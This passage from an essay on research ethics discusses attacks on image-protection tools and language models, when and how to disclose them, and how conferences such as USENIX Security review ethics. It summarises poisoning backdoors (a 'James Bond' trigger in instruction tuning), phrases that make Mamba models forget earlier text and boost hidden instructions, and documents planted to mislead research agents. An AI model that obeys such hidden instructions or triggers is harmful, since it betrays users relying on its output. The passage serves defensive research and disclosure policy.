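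The Glaze Project is fairly open about Glaze's limits. On its page explaining the tool, it calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and cites the Fawkes study, but lists only two known attacks, IMPRESS and the one by Hönig's team. It leaves out LightShed and *GLEAN* (2024), which reported promising results in removing version 2.1's protection within a few months of that version's release. The project also tells artists on the page that adding noise to a picture does not break Glaze, although Hönig's team had found that noise alone significantly weakened version 1.1.1. Artists need this information to decide what to post, and updating the page would be easy.

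Newer research suggests the underlying problem remains. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that the maker of a protection has to design it around a particular image model, while someone else can clean and edit the picture with a different one, without knowing which protection the artist used. *PREEMPT* (2026) tests how well protections survive ordinary edits and finds that most of the loss comes with the first substantial edit. A picture can therefore lose much of its protection without anyone trying to remove it.

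### Why a posted picture cannot be protected again

All these tools share the weakness that the user has to act first. Once a picture is online, a company or an imitator can copy it and wait for someone to find a way around the protection. The artist can later replace the picture with a better-protected version, but copies that others have already saved stay the same. Coordinated disclosure of an ordinary software flaw gives the vendor time to prepare a fix for existing users, but the developer of a protection tool cannot update those saved copies.

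The problem is worse for faces than for art. A model trained on photographs of someone aged 20 can still recognise that person at 30. An artist can at least develop a new style, though that is a lot to ask.

In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) uses this weakness to argue for publishing quickly. He wrote the essay after Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze team, criticised him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles. But he says that he also tries to limit the damage, and that the right time to publish depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw.

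When Carlini and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it, because OpenAI could change its own service. But artists cannot change pictures that other people have saved, and until they learn of a flaw, they may keep posting pictures with protection that does not work. Carlini therefore sent Zhao's group a draft to check for mistakes, but saw no reason to wait for a new version of Glaze.

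Another of his examples suggests that this rule is too simple, because whether people can act on a warning matters at least as much as whether the flaw can be fixed. As a student at Berkeley, he found a flaw that could have let him change other students' enrolment. The people who built the system had left, so nobody could fix the flaw quickly, but he kept it secret for four years because students had to use the system. A warning would have told attackers what to do without helping the students. Artists, however, can respond to a warning by posting less or giving up a tool that does not work.

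Carlini calls early publication "strictly better", which is true if the method will become public anyway, but not if it might have stayed unknown. Suppose artists have posted a million protected pictures and add 50,000 each month. If researchers publish a way around the protection now, they expose a million pictures, and if they wait six months, they expose 1.3 million. If they never publish and nobody else discovers the method, all the pictures stay protected.

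Toolmakers cannot fix protected pictures that imitators have already saved, which is also a reason for restraint in publishing an attack, since publication lets imitators use all of those pictures. Publication benefits artists who have not yet posted their work and harms those who trusted the tool earlier. This is a matter of justice in the Menlo Report's sense, and counting the exposed pictures would not show it.

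The case for restraint was weak in Hönig's study because most of its methods used software that already existed when the protection tools came out, and IMPRESS was already public. An imitator with ordinary skills could have found something similar. Restraint is easier to justify when a method takes rare expertise or a lot of computing power to discover. Researchers could then announce that the tool has failed and keep the details private for a while.

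Researchers who break a protective tool would have to convince its maker, who might otherwise tell users that the claim is wrong. The Glaze team disputed the IMPRESS results, and it understood a later attack better only once it had the attackers' code. Researchers could share their code privately with the toolmaker and an independent expert, who could then confirm the failure to users.

Telling a toolmaker about an attack shortly before publishing it can also help future users. Glaze 2.1 could not protect old pictures, but its makers released it soon after news of the attack, so artists could use it for new ones. Researchers should give a toolmaker enough time to prepare an update and a clear warning, but not so much that many more people post pictures they wrongly believe are protected. GLEAN suggests that an update may not help for long.

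The choice resembles the imaginary case of a medical implant that nobody can repair, whose patients had a right to know about its flaw. Artists also have a right to know that a tool does not work as they believe. The argument for telling them is stronger in one respect, because they can avoid further harm without giving up a medical treatment. But artists who need to show their work online have few good alternatives. According to the University of Cambridge, copyright protects particular works, not an artist's style.

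### Breaking defences before anyone relies on them

Researchers face a much easier decision when they break a defence that nobody uses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied 13 recent defences against adversarial examples from leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the inventors had already tested their defences against attacks designed to beat them, but the researchers still got past all 13 and made the models much less accurate than the inventors had reported.

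The researchers contacted every team of inventors before submitting the paper and offered to share code or altered inputs so the inventors could check the results. One team did not reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked. The researchers then released the code for all the attacks.

This notice was mainly to check the science. In his essay, Carlini says he began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, when "no one was really using" them, so he saw little benefit in delaying publication after he had told the inventors. That is a reasonable description of newly published academic defences, which few if any products would have adopted, but not of machine learning in general, which spam filters and face-recognition systems already used.

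Releasing attack code puts hardly anyone at risk when nobody depends on the defence, and it may stop a company from adopting something that does not work. But people had downloaded Fawkes and Glaze at least hundreds of thousands of times each before researchers published attacks on them. The makers of Glaze say they tested it extensively against known countermeasures. They could also have invited outside specialists to attack it before its release in March 2023, while no artist yet relied on it. Such a test could not have shown that Glaze would resist every future method, but it might have revealed how much its protection depended on the choice of training program.

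### When a more secure system harms the people it watches

The Fawkes study can also be seen as defence research, because it shows face-recognition companies how to resist poisoning. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue that such research can harm people even when it succeeds. Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. But a face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a company that improves its recognition of masked faces makes both easier to identify.

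The argument also applies to other attacks. Some reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data, so a person could find out whether a company had trained on their photograph, and perhaps sue. Others reveal how a model makes decisions, which could help someone show that a lender's model uses race or gender. A company that blocks these attacks may also prevent people from finding out how it treats them.

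Albert and colleagues describe how a contest over face recognition might escalate. A government uses it against peaceful protesters, who put on masks. The government improves its software to recognise partly covered faces, so the protesters switch to clothing and then glasses designed to fool it. The government then gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which leaves the protesters under more intrusive surveillance than before. Each step uses technology that already existed in some form, though the researchers admit that the scenario may sound far-fetched.

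The Fawkes study gives their argument some support. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues wanted laws against intrusive face recognition, but they also described a model that resisted Fawkes and a detector that could identify its users, and they released code to reproduce their experiments. A company could use this work to strengthen surveillance, but it could also have defeated Fawkes by waiting for newer models, so the study probably gave it only limited help. The warning that Fawkes fails was valuable to people deciding whether to post photographs. The detector is harder to justify, because the researchers could have shown this without it.

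Disguises differ from altered photographs because the wearer can respond to changes in the system. Someone whose glasses no longer fool the system can try another pair, which is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think this kind of contest favours the wearer. But the wearer loses that advantage if the video is kept, because police who store footage of a protest can analyse it years later with a better model, when the protesters can no longer change the disguises they wore.

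The best reply to Albert and her colleagues' argument is that many people want face recognition to be secure. A customer whose bank checks their face wants the system to reject impostors like the thieves in the Chinese tax fraud. Weak systems can also harm bystanders, because the printed glasses described earlier could make a system mistake the wearer for someone else, who might then become a suspect. Researchers who publish a general defence cannot limit it to good uses, but if they publish nothing, they leave these people less secure.

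Leaving surveillance systems insecure is also a poor way to protect civil liberties, because it helps only people who know which disguise currently works. A ban on scanning faces at protests would protect everyone there, including people who don't know about adversarial glasses. By 2020, some American cities had banned local police from using face recognition.

This reply is much less convincing in a country whose government would ignore such a law. There, Albert and colleagues' recommendations are more useful than their general warning. They want companies that sell machine-learning systems to investigate customers' human-rights records, and to refuse to make a system more resistant to attack if the customer is likely to use it against protesters. Unlike a researcher publishing a paper, a company can ask who will use its work. Albert and colleagues concede that voluntary rules have often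 failed to stop governments from abusing spyware.

Researchers can still choose which problems to work on. Making a phone better at rejecting impostors helps its owner and does little for mass surveillance, whereas making a camera better at recognising masked people in a crowd mainly helps whoever is watching them.

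## What authors of attack papers say about ethics

Many attack papers include an ethics statement, a short passage explaining why the researchers thought the work was safe to do and publish. Several security conferences now require one, but many papers on attacks against language models appear elsewhere, sometimes with no mention of ethics.

### A survey of 80 papers

Lent and colleagues measured how often researchers who attack or defend language software discuss ethics. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers from that field, for the word "security" combined with terms such as "backdoor" and "adversarial". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. They ended up with 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

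They first looked for an ethics section in each paper. If there was none, they read the parts where researchers usually reflect on their work, such as the introduction and conclusion, and then searched the whole text for words containing "ethic". They looked for mentions of misuse and coordinated disclosure in a similar way. They also followed links to code to check whether any was there.

Of the papers reviewed, 41 (51%) did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned possible misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure. The code for 36% of the papers was unavailable because the researchers had not released it, the link was broken or the page was empty.

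The researchers in the sample also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Papers on backdoors mentioned misuse most often and papers on adversarial examples least often. Some teams wrote that nobody could misuse the defences they had built, while another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it. The warning is more realistic, and the dispute over face recognition shows that a defence can harm people even when it works as intended.

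Some teams designed their experiments to protect people. One planted fake personal details in its training data and tried to recover those, so it exposed nobody's real records.

Almost all the papers (97%) used English, and only one dealt with a language that has very little data and software (Tibetan). This gap is ethical as well as scientific, because attackers can get past some models' safety features by writing in such languages. But Lent and colleagues warn that researchers who treat a minority language only as test material may alienate its speakers. They recommend working with representatives of the community, though they admit that waiting for consent could leave speakers exposed for longer.

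The finding about disclosure needs the most caution, because Lent and colleagues could count only what researchers wrote down, and some may have warned a company privately. In many papers, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, or older ones such as Google's BERT, which few people would expect anyone to repair. Researchers who only proposed defences may have had no new flaw to report. A fairer measure would count only papers in which researchers found a new weakness in a model that someone still maintains. Even so, it was unclear from papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, whether the researchers had told the company.

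The sample includes at least 35% of the papers on language security at the field's main conferences, so it probably represents those conferences fairly well. It does not cover image recognition, speech or preprints.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) found a similar pattern in a neighbouring field, research on AI agents that break into computers by themselves. Happe and Cito later extended their study to 2026. The studies of the two fields used different definitions, so the comparison is rough.

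| | Language security (80 papers) | AI hacking agents (54 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed ethics | 49% | 68% |
| Mentioned misuse or dual use | 37% | 57% |
| Made code available | 64% | 39% |
| Said they had told a vendor about a flaw | None | One paper |

Happe and Cito's main finding is that researchers protect their experiments much better than they protect the public. Researchers described a precaution such as isolating the agent from other computers in 91% of the papers, but a concrete measure against later misuse in only 15%. The 15% includes only papers that reported a flaw, restricted access to the code, or gave advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general security advice would raise the figure to at least 31%, but most papers would still include no measure to help defenders.

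### Three ethics statements

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied the stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. Developers sometimes collect examples for this stage from the public. In one experiment, the researchers used 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, to make a model treat texts containing "James Bond" as positive. The model then misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase, even on tasks whose training data the researchers had not poisoned.

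Wan and colleagues give three reasons why publishing was responsible. They experimented only on open models and datasets, so they did not directly harm users or companies. An attacker would still face obstacles, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on only a small fraction of the queries users submitted. Finally, they sent an advance copy of the paper to the creators of many popular models and chatbots.

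The advance copy is the best of these safeguards, and no team in Lent and colleagues' sample reported doing as much. But Wan and colleagues do not say how early they sent it or whether anyone replied. The argument about InstructGPT is weaker. If a company trained on one query in 100, an attacker could use a simple program to submit 10,000 poisoned queries, and about 100 of them would get into the training data. In their introduction, Wan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's use of customers' queries as a reason to worry about poisoning.

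In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that certain short phrases make Mamba, a newer type of model, forget the text that came before them. Most language models can look back at earlier words, but Mamba keeps a running summary of what it has read, and these phrases overwrite much of it. Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, the phrases are adversarial examples because they change the model's input and not its training data.

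The team also tested Jamba, an AI21 Labs model built largely from Mamba components. The success score of instructions hidden in a text rose from 0.49 to 0.74 when such a phrase came before them.

In their ethics statement, Le Mercier and colleagues argue that peer-reviewed publication serves the community better than secrecy, which would leave people unaware of threats that "determined adversaries could independently discover". They encourage anyone who uses their tools to find more flaws to follow coordinated disclosure, but do not mention telling AI21 Labs about the flaw they found. They say their code is for defensive research only, yet they released it under the MIT licence, which lets people use it for any purpose.

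Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, examine how attackers might help one another. For example, one attacker might poison a model so that another can learn more about its private training data. Their ethics statement is the most thorough of the three. They list the people the work could affect, including those whose data a model has learned from, and admit that the work "may lower the barrier" for attackers.

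Their safeguards are less convincing. They point out that they used attacks already published by others, but their main contribution is a way to predict which attacks strengthen each other. They used it to find and test five new combinations. In one test, an attacker who could reconstruct some of a model's training data worked out the make-up of the whole dataset with 88% accuracy, up from 63%. Another safeguard, "defensive framing", changes how the paper presents the attacks without limiting what a reader can do with them.

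In their ethics statement, Duddu and colleagues justify publication partly by stating that colluding adversaries "already exist in practice". The real examples in their introduction come from cryptocurrency fraud and markets for stolen data. For machine learning, the introduction includes only the claim that collusion is feasible. The research may still be worth publishing, but the paper doesn't fully support this justification.

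### Would attackers find it anyway?

Researchers often argue, as Le Mercier and colleagues do, that attackers could discover a flaw without help. To support this, they would need to show how hard the discovery was. They could describe the problem to several skilled teams that had not seen the result and record how many solved it within a month. Such a test would somewhat exaggerate the risk, because the teams would know there was something to find.

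None of the three papers reports such a test, though Le Mercier and colleagues come closest to supplying evidence. Their simplest phrases are in ordinary language, resemble known tricks for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, and require no access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user could have found one by accident. A user is much less likely to have found the phrases that the researchers optimised by computer with full access to a model.

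*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a review of attacks, makes the related argument that the attacks it describes are already public and that a clear overview helps defenders more than attackers who are "willing to read several dozen papers in any case". But less determined attackers benefit when someone else does the reading. The review limits this benefit by describing the attacks in general terms and leaving out harmful prompts and code.

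Even if attackers would find a flaw on their own, publishing it reduces the harm only if doing so brings a defence sooner, as in the worked example about withholding a result.

### Does secrecy fail?

Security specialists have largely rejected "security through obscurity", protecting a system by hiding its weaknesses. Lent and colleagues explain that secrecy is hard to maintain, makes people feel safer than they are, and conflicts with openness in science.

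These are good reasons not to rely on secrecy forever, but they do not rule out the short delay that coordinated disclosure requires. Le Mercier and colleagues write as if publication and secrecy were the only options, but they could have told AI21 Labs first and published later.

To judge how long secrecy can last, researchers would need to know how often and how quickly attackers learn of flaws that others have kept private. Companies could provide some of this evidence by recording how often a second person reports a flaw, or an attacker exploits it, before the company has dealt with it. None of the three ethics statements includes such figures.

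### Does awareness help defenders?

According to Lent and colleagues, researchers generally justify attack papers by the need to raise awareness. The best evidence for this justification would be defenders changing something because of a paper, as the maintainers of six datasets did after Carlini's team told them about expired domains. Researchers cannot know in advance whether defenders will act, but they can at least suggest steps to take.

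Wan and colleagues tested two partial defences. The first discarded the 6.3% of training examples that the model predicted worst, which removed half of the poison. After retraining, the share of negative texts that the model misjudged fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 3%. The second stopped training early, which reduced that share to 21.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 4.5%. A developer would have to accept such a loss of accuracy without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the data.

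Le Mercier and colleagues later built CLASP, a detector for their attack. It scored 99.3% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, although they tested it only on résumé-screening software. The detector shows that studying the attack was useful, but it is weaker evidence for publishing the attack, because the team that built it already knew about the flaw.

### Is it enough to attack only open models?

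Attacking a downloaded copy of an open model is a closed test, but this reduces only the harm from doing the research, because someone may later use the published method on another model. Wan and colleagues, for example, designed their attack for an attacker who cannot see inside the target model, and used a separate model to choose the poisoned examples.

Researchers who justify publishing an attack by saying it poses little practical risk would need to show that it fails on systems in use or requires access outsiders don't have. The safest way to check whether it works on a system in use is to ask the company that runs the system to try it on a private copy.

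Open models also have users, who can be harder to warn than the customers of a single service.

### Why coordinated disclosure suits trained models badly

Lent and colleagues point out that a developer usually cannot fix a trained model by changing a few lines of code. The weakness may be part of how the model works, or fixing it may require retraining that is too expensive. OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems, excludes such flaws because the company cannot fix them directly. When LAION took down its LAION-5B dataset, companies that had already trained models on it still had to decide whether to retrain those models or accept the risk that the models would produce illegal images.

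Researchers who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. Many companies build their products on another developer's model, and Piao and colleagues note that a researcher may not know which one. The company may be unable to change the model, and the model's developer may not know the product exists. If poisoned data caused the flaw, the dataset's maintainers also need to know. An older open model may have no one maintaining it, even if its owner is well known.

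A developer who repairs an open model cannot recall copies people have downloaded. Lent and colleagues suggest emailing the model's creators or posting a notice on the site where they share it. A notice may warn new users, but many people who already have a copy will probably never see it.

Some attacks work on models from several developers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLARE-AI* that whoever finds such a flaw has to report it to each company separately, because companies do not normally pass reports on. Telling more companies makes a leak more likely, and one company's fix may reveal the flaw before the others are ready. Lent and colleagues add that researchers can test an attack on many models automatically, but disclosing it usually requires a personal exchange with each company.

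Companies do not always respond when researchers report a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues cite a team that told several developers of commercial language software that an invisible change to a text could disrupt their models. The team received few replies, and most of the developers did not fix the problem at the time.

Disclosure is much easier when one company runs the model and can change how people use it. Lent and colleagues give the example of researchers who found a way to steal part of a commercial model, told OpenAI, and published only after the company had reduced the risk. The problem of expired domains was also fairly easy to disclose, because each dataset had known maintainers who could add checksums without retraining a model.

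Even when no complete fix exists, an early warning can help a developer filter the next training set, check a model's answers or tell customers what to avoid. Piao and colleagues found only seven references to data poisoning in companies' disclosure policies, six of which treated it as a flaw that researchers could report. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting companies 60 to 90 days before publication. This may be long enough to add a filter but too short to retrain a large model, so researchers should ask what the company can do in that time and tell readers if the flaw remains.

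### Proposals for reporting flaws and protecting researchers

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would send each report to everyone it concerns. Meta could ask for all reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency could ask for all reports related to cybersecurity.

Longpre and colleagues have built FLARE-AI, a reporting system with a similar purpose. They first compared 12 existing systems and found that one form had seven questions and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

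With FLARE-AI, a researcher fills in one form with only six required questions, then can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. It covers all kinds of AI flaws, an approach based on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with the same lead author.

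A shared form should make it easier to report a flaw that affects many models, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through shared training data for future work, although a poisoned public dataset would cause such flaws. Each developer who receives a report still has to find a remedy.

Both groups also want a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action for researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of disclosure policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that do not. In 2022, the US Justice Department advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but Lent and colleagues point out that this advice is not a legal exemption.

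Without legal protection, researchers may keep a flaw to themselves or publish it anonymously without warning the company. But a safe harbour does not make an experiment ethical. A company can let researchers test its chatbot, but it cannot consent for customers who might receive false answers, just as senior kernel developers could not consent for other maintainers. Safe-harbour rules should therefore require researchers to use their own accounts and to poison only private copies of data.

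### Whether to withhold code

Lent and colleagues want researchers to release code when appropriate. They argue that attackers will make time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are too busy with other work to do so. This is probably true of skilled attackers, but released code mostly helps less skilled ones, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted. Withholding code therefore helps most when an attack is hard to rebuild. It probably delays attackers less than it used to, because AI coding tools can help people rebuild a program from a description.

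Defenders who have to rebuild an attack may make mistakes and test their defence against a weaker version. The makers of Glaze had this problem until other researchers shared their code. Withholding code also makes it harder for scientists to check a result. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tests AI systems on software flaws, some of them not yet public. The researchers withheld the private targets, attack instructions, patches and detailed logs while disclosure was under way, and acknowledge that this limits how well others can repeat the work independently. They could release more once the vendors have fixed the flaws.

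Researchers can also release only some of their material. *FORGE* (2026) covers documents planted to mislead AI agents that are researching a question. The team released its evaluation code and a defence, but withheld the finished attack documents and the programs for making and spreading them. A developer can use the evaluation code but has to write the attack documents from the description in the paper. This is a reasonable compromise, because a company that runs such an agent can do the extra work more easily than a casual attacker can.

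Researchers can also give the complete code to people who identify themselves and explain why they need it, as the LightShed team does. Someone then has to decide who qualifies, and independent researchers may find it harder to get access.

Most researchers who do not release code give no safety reason. In Happe and Cito's sample, 43% of the papers did not mention whether the code was available, and only 7% stated that the researchers had withheld or restricted it for security. Another 11% omitted the full code but included the prompts that directed the AI agent's attacks, which may have given attackers much of what they needed. Lent and colleagues counted broken links and empty pages as missing code, and these were probably not meant as precautions.

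Lent and colleagues ask researchers to explain any decision to withhold code, and to consider whether to publish a finding if its code is too dangerous to release. The explanation would help readers, but a finding can be safe to publish even when its code is not, because it may warn people who don't need the code. For example, developers could learn from the 250-document study without its code or data.

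All three teams whose statements appear above released their code. Le Mercier and colleagues would have gained little by withholding their simplest phrases, which an ordinary chatbot user could write. Wan and colleagues had a better reason to delay releasing their code, because their attack, as they acknowledged, got past sensible defences at the time. They could have published the paper with its partial defences and withheld the program that selects poisoned examples until the companies that received the advance copy had time to respond.

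## How conferences review the ethics of attack research

About half of the language-security papers that Lent and colleagues surveyed did not discuss ethics. A conference can change this by refusing to consider papers that leave it out. USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, introduced such a rule for 2025, made it more detailed for 2026 and dropped it for 2027.

### How the rules developed

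*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of ethics rules through 99 calls for papers, the documents in which conferences invite submissions and set requirements. The calls came from the leading conferences USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, CCS and NDSS. The team also interviewed ten senior researchers who had chaired a committee or part of a conference, and ten junior researchers, mostly doctoral students.

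USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention ethics in its call for papers, in a single sentence in 2013. Interviewees recalled that in the 2000s a programme committee could meet in one room and discuss every paper, so ethical worries came up without a formal procedure. Conferences later grew too large for such meetings. USENIX (2024) reported 2,176 valid submissions that year, 53% more than the previous record, and a programme committee of 356 people.

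In 2022 the programme chairs asked 15 experienced reviewers to deal with papers that raised ethical concerns. This was the conference's first research ethics committee, and the IEEE symposium set one up at about the same time. Nine of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the Linux study as a reason for the growing attention to ethics, though one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way.

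| Conference year | Change at USENIX Security |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The call for papers mentions ethics in one sentence. |
| 2022 | A group of 15 reviewers handles ethical concerns. |
| 2025 | Every paper must discuss ethics and gets an extra page for it. |
| 2026 | Every paper must have an ethics appendix of up to one page, normally with a stakeholder analysis. |
| 2027 | The ethics appendix is recommended but no longer mandatory. |

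USENIX's rule requiring an ethics section took effect in the first of two submission rounds for 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX rejected more than 20% of papers in that round, mainly because they had no ethics section. Papers rejected for this reason had failed a formal requirement, and nobody had judged the research unethical.

*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the programme chairs' figures for the whole year. The chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking submission policies, up from 100, or about 4%, the year before. The ethics rule may not explain the whole increase, because USENIX also introduced a rule on sharing artefacts in 2025. Of the 350 rejections, 245 came in the first round and 105 in the second. If 245 papers were more than a fifth of the first round, the second round had at least 1,160 papers and the chairs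 rejected at most about 9% of them on these grounds, so most authors had apparently learned the rule by then.

For 2026, USENIX made the requirement more specific. Authors had to analyse the effects on every stakeholder or justify using another method. When registering a paper, they had to confirm that they had read the guidelines and believed their research and their plans for it were ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

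### Why the appendix became optional

In July 2026 the conference reversed its position. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists the change without giving an explicit reason. The closest the organisers come to one is saying that they expect most papers to use established methods and need only "limited ethical analysis". They want authors and reviewers to save their effort for research with new or substantial risks.

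Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every paper, and the conference can still reject one on ethical grounds. The main change is that authors who leave out the ethics appendix may get questions instead of an automatic rejection. They can submit a paper without explaining whom its code might harm, but they must still include an appendix on their artefacts and explain why any code is missing.

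The change makes sense for a paper that proves a theorem about encryption. It is riskier for attack research, because authors who do not notice an ethical problem in their work may skip an optional appendix. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to them. Davis and colleagues suggest that ethics discussions may be weak because authors are unaware of what their work could lead to.

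An established method can also produce a dangerous result. Hu and colleagues developed their harmful backdoor in routine closed tests, then released the code without an ethics statement. Under the 2027 rules, a similar team could easily assume its work was the ordinary case.

Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section mandatory but letting authors certify that they are exempt after answering a few questions. This would be better than leaving the choice entirely to authors. A simple version could require the full appendix for any paper that presents a new attack, deceives people or tests a live system.

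### What the guidelines ask of an attack paper

USENIX's 2027 call still refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. Their most definite rule is that researchers must report a flaw to those responsible before submitting the paper, or argue convincingly that waiting is better for the people affected. USENIX may reject a paper that does neither. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened. Le Mercier and colleagues, for instance, would have had to tell AI21 Labs that their attack worked on its Jamba model or explain why they had not.

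The rule is harder to follow for poisoning because researchers may not know who has trained a model on a vulnerable dataset. An agency such as CISA can coordinate warnings but cannot repair a trained model.

Authors who experiment on live systems without consent must explain why they needed the method, how they reduced the risks and which risks remained. They should consider safer methods even if these are more difficult, and they cannot justify an experiment only by citing a similar earlier one. Wu and Lu would have had to explain why they tested real kernel maintainers instead of using a simulated project.

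Researchers must justify deception separately and should normally explain it to participants afterwards, even if it was mild. USENIX slightly loosened its rule on breaking a website's terms of service. In 2025 it wanted the justification in the paper, but for 2026 it accepted that authors might leave out some or all of the details. This protects researchers from legal trouble but makes their decision harder for readers to check.

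The guidelines also cover the research team. Junior members should be able to make decisions that are right for them, which matters when a professor asks a student to upload false data or wear experimental equipment.

The advice on dual use is much vaguer. USENIX notes that defenders and attackers can both use a faster way of finding software flaws, and asks authors to consider this when they choose a project and when they publish. It gives no test for deciding when the risk of misuse is too high. A separate rule for machine-learning papers is more useful because it requires authors to describe the attacker they have in mind, how widely the attack applies and how practical it is. Reviewers need this information to estimate the chance of misuse.

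USENIX also tells authors that the right decision may be to abandon a project or leave its results unpublished. Anyone submitting a paper has already decided against both, so this advice can help only people who read it before they begin. USENIX condemns researchers who foresee that an activity may do harm, go ahead anyway, and then describe how others could avoid the harm. Taken literally, that would forbid almost any experiment with a known risk, but the aim is presumably to stop researchers from using a paper's lessons to excuse harm they foresaw.

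### Artefacts that attackers could use

Security conferences increasingly want authors to share artefacts so that others can check the results. For attack papers, this conflicts with the advice to prevent misuse. In 2026 USENIX required authors to submit artefacts with their papers but allowed exceptions, including one for attack methods that people could misuse before defences were in place. Authors had to explain what they left out.

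The conference's separate instructions on artefacts gave the example of zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws the vendor has not yet fixed. USENIX expected authors who withheld such an item to share everything else, and warned that it would reject papers whose authors withheld artefacts without good reason.

Under the 2026 rules, if authors gave reviewers an artefact, the conference would accept the paper only on condition that the artefact stayed public. As a side effect, a team that wanted reviewers to check a dangerous attack could have committed itself to publishing it.

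Under its 2027 rules, USENIX asks authors to give reviewers the artefacts in confidence wherever possible and to note which ones will not become public. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for keeping artefacts private. Reviewers who receive the artefacts can confirm that an attack works even if it is not released publicly.

Neither version specifies how long authors may withhold an attack. The 2026 exception refers to the time before defences are deployed, which suits software that a vendor can repair within months, but a complete defence against poisoning may never exist. Authors could instead name a date or event, such as a dataset adding checksums, after which they will reconsider withholding the attack.

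### How an ethics committee handles a paper

The chairs of research ethics committees described the usual procedure to Hantke and colleagues:

1. A reviewer flags a possible ethical problem on the review form.
2. One or two members of the ethics committee read the paper and send questions to the authors through the submission system.
3. The authors reply, and the committee tries to resolve the problem with them.
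4. The committee recommends what to do.
5. The programme chairs decide whether to accept the paper, and can publish it with a statement about the ethical concerns.

At USENIX Security in 2024, at least two committee members reviewed each flagged paper and joined the reviewers' discussion. The ten-member committee included Tadayoshi Kohno, who had helped write the paper on ethical dilemmas in security, and Thorsten Holz, who had co-signed the IEEE symposium's statement on the Linux study.

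The procedure works best for problems that authors can still correct during the review, such as forgetting to tell a vendor about a flaw. If authors deceived people without good reason, an explanation will not undo it, and most interviewees thought a conference should reject such work even if the results are impressive. One junior researcher disagreed, arguing that publishing the finding would let more people look for a solution.

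Conferences have published some controversial studies with a warning, a compromise that satisfies few people. An example is Encore, a 2015 project on Internet censorship that raised fears for people in repressive countries. One interviewee valued the openness, but another thought such papers set a bad example. Readers who find a preprint may never see the warning.

A bigger weakness is that the committee sees a paper only if a reviewer flags a problem. Technical reviewers may concentrate on whether an attack works and overlook who could use it. One interviewee suggested that the committee also check a random sample of unflagged papers. This would take some extra work, but it would show the chairs how many problems reviewers miss.

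Committees also need a wider range of expertise. In 2025 USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical members to review papers, and two interviewees said this worked well. CCS has no central committee and relies on the chairs of its subject areas, who know the technical field but may judge similar cases differently. One interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

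### Do mandatory statements improve research?

Ethics had become a more common subject in papers even before USENIX made it compulsory. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four conferences for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". These terms hardly appeared until the late 2000s, but 22.3% of the papers from 2024 contained them, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The increase may partly reflect a growing number of studies involving people, and a paper can mention a review board without discussing ethics in depth.

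In a 2025 study, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that researchers often reported approval by a review board or disclosure to a vendor but seldom weighed the harms of their work against its benefits. They also interviewed 24 security researchers, who wanted to act ethically but used different values and methods to decide what that meant. Many relied on instinct, experience and earlier papers, and some had trouble identifying everyone their work could affect.

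A required stakeholder analysis addresses some of these problems directly. More than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing an ethics section helped them think. One interviewee had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference, and used the same reasoning for later papers.

Others did only enough to satisfy the rule. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or asking a language model to write the section. A senior researcher compared the rule to complicated password requirements, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Authors also struggled to keep up with requirements that differed between conferences and changed from year to year.

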